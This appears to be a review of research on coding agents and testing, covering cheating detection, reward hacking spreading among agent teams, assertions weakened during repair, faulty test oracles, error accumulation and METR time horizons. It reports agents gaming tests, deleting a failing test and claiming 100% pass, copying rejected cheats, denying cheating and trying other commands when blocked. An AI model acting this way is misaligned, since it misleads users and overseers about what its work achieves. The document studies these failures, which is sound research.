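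The judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. A program with an ordinary bug also fails hidden tests, so a failure doesn't show that the agent cheated. Hidden tests are still useful to a user who only needs to know whether the program works, and who can reject it either way.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is less useful. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

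Restricting access helps too, though agents can look for ways around a restriction. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, the agents tried other commands. The measurements are also becoming more dependable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into realistic tasks, so software can automatically record when an agent uses one.

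Rejecting a cheat may not stop agents from cheating if they can still see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

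The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid assigned agents to these conditions and changed only what they saw, so exposure caused the difference. The agents saw teammates' cheats, but a single agent's own transcript may affect it similarly. If so, restarting an agent after a rejected cheat would be safer than letting it continue.

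### Tests that weaken during repair

Agents also write tests, and repeatedly revising a test until it passes can make it useless. The case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a test that required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth round of repair, the agent changed the test to accept any value that JavaScript treats as true, which includes every number except zero. In another case, the agent failed several times to repair a test, then removed it and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

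*Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, Yu and Yuan, 2026) measured how assertions weaken during repair, using 500 tests from 38 open-source Java projects. Each test lacked its final assertion, the line that states what the result should be. A model had to write that line, either from a single prompt or with ChatAssert, a system that runs the test and asks for repairs when it fails. In one case, ChatAssert's assertion first required a count of exactly 1, then a count above zero, and finally only that the object being tested existed.

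The researchers measured how strict the assertions were by planting small faults in the programs and counting how many each test caught, relative to the original human-written test. The table gives results for Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-5-mini. The figures for faults caught cover only the tests that every method managed to make pass.

| Method | Tests that pass: Qwen / GPT | Faults caught: Qwen / GPT |
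|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 55.0% / 61.4% | 92.8% / 91.7% |
| ChatAssert, with repair | 68.4% / 73.2% | 87.5% / 86.3% |
| DCAware, without repair | 80.8% / 88.2% | 93.7% / 92.8% |

The drop of about five points is larger than it looks, because even an assertion that is always true scores about 40%. Some faults crash the program before it reaches the assertion. Repair therefore removed about a tenth of what a real assertion adds above that baseline. The repair loop still caught more faults overall than the single prompt, because it produced more working tests. Assertions that first passed in later rounds were the weakest, though those rounds also contained the harder cases.

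DCAware, the researchers' own method, does better by giving the model more information before it writes. The model requests the values it needs, a debugger reads them from the running program, and the model writes the assertion once. This cost $0.87 for all 500 tests with GPT-5-mini, compared with $3.13 for ChatAssert. It works because these tests are meant only to catch later changes, so the program's current behavior counts as correct. If the program already has a bug, DCAware would write the incorrect result into the test as the correct one.

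### Tests with wrong answers

A test can also be worthless because its expected answer is wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models write tests for programming contest problems. They checked the tests for 114 problems against three accepted programs. On inputs where all three programs gave the same output, one model's expected output matched it 28% of the time and the other's 50%.

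A common shortcut is to run one accepted program and use its output as the right answer. This fails when the input breaks the problem's rules. For example, if the input must be a list with at least one number, an accepted program might return 0 for an empty list while another crashes. The crash would count as a fault, although programs don't need to handle empty lists. A search for tests that catch many faults would then favour invalid inputs.

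Liang and colleagues measured how much this exaggerates progress. When software altered the models' test inputs, the tests seemed to catch 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points more faulty programs on the 114 problems. After the researchers removed every test on which the other accepted programs disagreed, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 2.2 points. On another 142 problems, the gains disappeared. With the same number of candidates, asking the models for new tests did 6.0 to 18.8 points better than altering old ones.

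They also tried a three-round loop that told the model which faulty programs each of its earlier tests had caught. A placebo version scrambled this information but kept everything else the same. Scores with real feedback were 0.1 points higher than with the placebo for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. In a follow-up on 138 more problems, scores with real feedback were 2.0 and 0.3 points higher. Both models are small, and real feedback may still have a modest benefit, but these results resemble what Verma found with a placebo for code repair.

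When the same model writes both the code and the tests, it can misunderstand the task in the same way twice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines repairs to code after an outside library has changed. When the small model Qwen3-8B tested its own repairs, its tests let through 24.0% of the wrong ones, compared with 7.0% for a separate test writer. Part of the gap arose because Qwen3-8B wrote fewer valid tests. On tasks where it wrote at least one valid test, its tests let through about 10 of its 76 wrong repairs, and the separate writer's let through 2.

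The same study suggests that a test writer's ability matters more than its independence from the model that wrote the repair. Across four model families, an average of 16.1% of wrong repairs passed the tests when the same model had written both, compared with 18.7% when a different model had written the tests. Each comparison included few wrong repairs, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, having another model write the tests helps if that model is stronger, but may not if it is merely different.

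### How early mistakes lead to later ones

Even an agent that has good tests and doesn't game them must get many steps right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%. This assumes that the error rate stays at 1%, but it can rise through *self-conditioning*, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes once its context contains earlier ones. A model produces a likely continuation of its context, and a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

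Suppose the error rate per step is 1% until the first mistake and 5% afterward. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the average number of mistakes is about 2.5, up from 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Self-conditioning therefore harms runs that might otherwise have recovered from a single mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a long but simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and supplied the plan and all the necessary facts. They then planted different numbers of errors in the record of earlier turns. Models did worse on later turns when the record contained more errors. This also happened with larger models, but not with reasoning models.

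This agrees with the experiments on planted errors, where reasoning training nearly removed models' blind spot for their own mistakes. Reasoning models can still go wrong on long coding jobs, though. A model can easily recompute a wrong total in a transcript, but an agent that misreads a specification may build several files on the misreading, and rechecking only the current step won't reveal it.

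### Task length and the gap between 50% and 80%

METR measures the length of tasks that agents can handle. It records how long skilled people take on each task, then estimates a model's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and research (METR, 2026). The horizon is based on human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours.

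Horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdko, a LessWrong user who posted METR's figures. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Someone who can tolerate one failure in five could plan around tasks of about an hour, while someone who needs 99% success would have to plan around much shorter ones.

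The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is too wide to be a sign of accumulating errors. If a model had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. If mistakes became more likely as the work went on, success would fall off faster and the ratio would be smaller. The actual ratios are 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Claude Opus 4.6. A more likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so it fails some short ones and completes some very long ones. Self-conditioning may still occur, but we can't tell from these figures.

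Cheating has made the measurement unreliable for newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The suite also has few hard tasks left for newer models, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

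Code that passes its tests may still not be ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined the work of early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked correctly but that the projects could not use as it stood, because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality. The automatic tests did not check for these problems, so a loop that ran until the tests passed would have stopped before fixing them.

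### Twenty-six ways to ask for better testing

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), Luu examined whether instructions to test properly are enough to overcome agents' poor testing. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol implemented Zstd, a widely used compression format, from its public specification. Luu compared 26 prompt conditions. One added no instructions about testing, and most of the others named a technique or a tool. He also tried four "skills", which are guidance files that an agent can open. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and a run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

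Luu wrote down his guesses beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away the results. Test-driven development means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Formal methods use mathematical proof or exhaustive checking.

| Guess | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development will do worse | 55% | It did |
| Formal methods will not do better | 52% | Most scored below the plain prompt |
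| "Make no mistakes" will not help | 95% | Slightly higher score, probably by chance |
| A popular Rust testing skill will not help | 65% | Almost level with the plain prompt |
| The official skill for Hegel, a testing library, will not help | 65% | No better, and 26% to 41% more expensive |
| A security firm's testing skill will not help | 55% | Below average |

The plain prompt did well above average. Luu read what the agents had done and found that they mostly wrote their usual tests and used the named technique superficially. Agents with a proof tool proved statements that followed trivially from their own assumptions. Agents asked to try random inputs mostly fed in meaningless bytes, which the program rejected at once. Only 10 of those 160 runs generated random but well-formed data, and 5 of them found real bugs.

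The tests also tended to use inputs that could not reveal the program's mistakes. One part of the format splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass. Another part requires the program to reverse the order of some bits, and some agents tested this with a sequence that reads the same in both directions. One agent failed because its test used such a sequence, even though the agent had identified the reversal as risky, worked out the answer independently and audited its code.

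Asking agents to check their work had the limits described in the section on self-review. When agents had to audit their finished code, 151 of 160 reported a problem and changed something, but they often repeated the original mistake in the audit. Overall, they did about as well as agents with the plain prompt, at a higher cost. Running agents in a simple loop did not make up for a lower effort level. Their results were worse, and they stopped improving before reaching the same correctness.

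The exact ranking means little because if all 30 conditions had the same true success rate of 77%, the average at the higher effort level, the luckiest would still score nearly 10 points above it. Luu's own short skill scored highest, but agents almost never followed its advice to re-derive results in a fresh context. The hidden tests are also limited, since Luu designed them to check cases that follow fairly easily from the specification, not rare ones.

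Prompting an agent to use a technique is also a poor test of the technique, because the agent may not follow the instruction. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an August 2026 article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes agents that were told to use test-driven development but wrote the code first, or never confirmed that a new test failed. Luu also found that agents told to use test-driven development had a failing test before most of the code in only 67 of 160 runs.

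Much of this is already out of date for a newer model. Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model passed all the hidden Zstd tests in over 99% of runs at medium effort, for about $1 per run. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 63% of runs, for $3.50 each. GPT-6 Astra also used testing and verification techniques more competently, and its random tests exercised the program properly and found important bugs.

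To find a task that was still hard, Luu had agents reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. The agents took about 14 turns on average and could see some of the tests but not others. No condition reached full correctness. Many of the techniques now did better than the plain prompt, but test-driven development fell behind again. Its hidden-test scores were low relative to its visible ones, as one would expect if agents were fitting their code to the visible tests.

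Luu is cautious about this explanation because another condition that produced many small tests did not have the same gap. Each condition had only 25 runs, although the experiment cost about $90,000 at list prices. When runs build on their own earlier code, an early decision can also shape everything that follows, so the runs diverge widely and a few unlucky ones can move an average.
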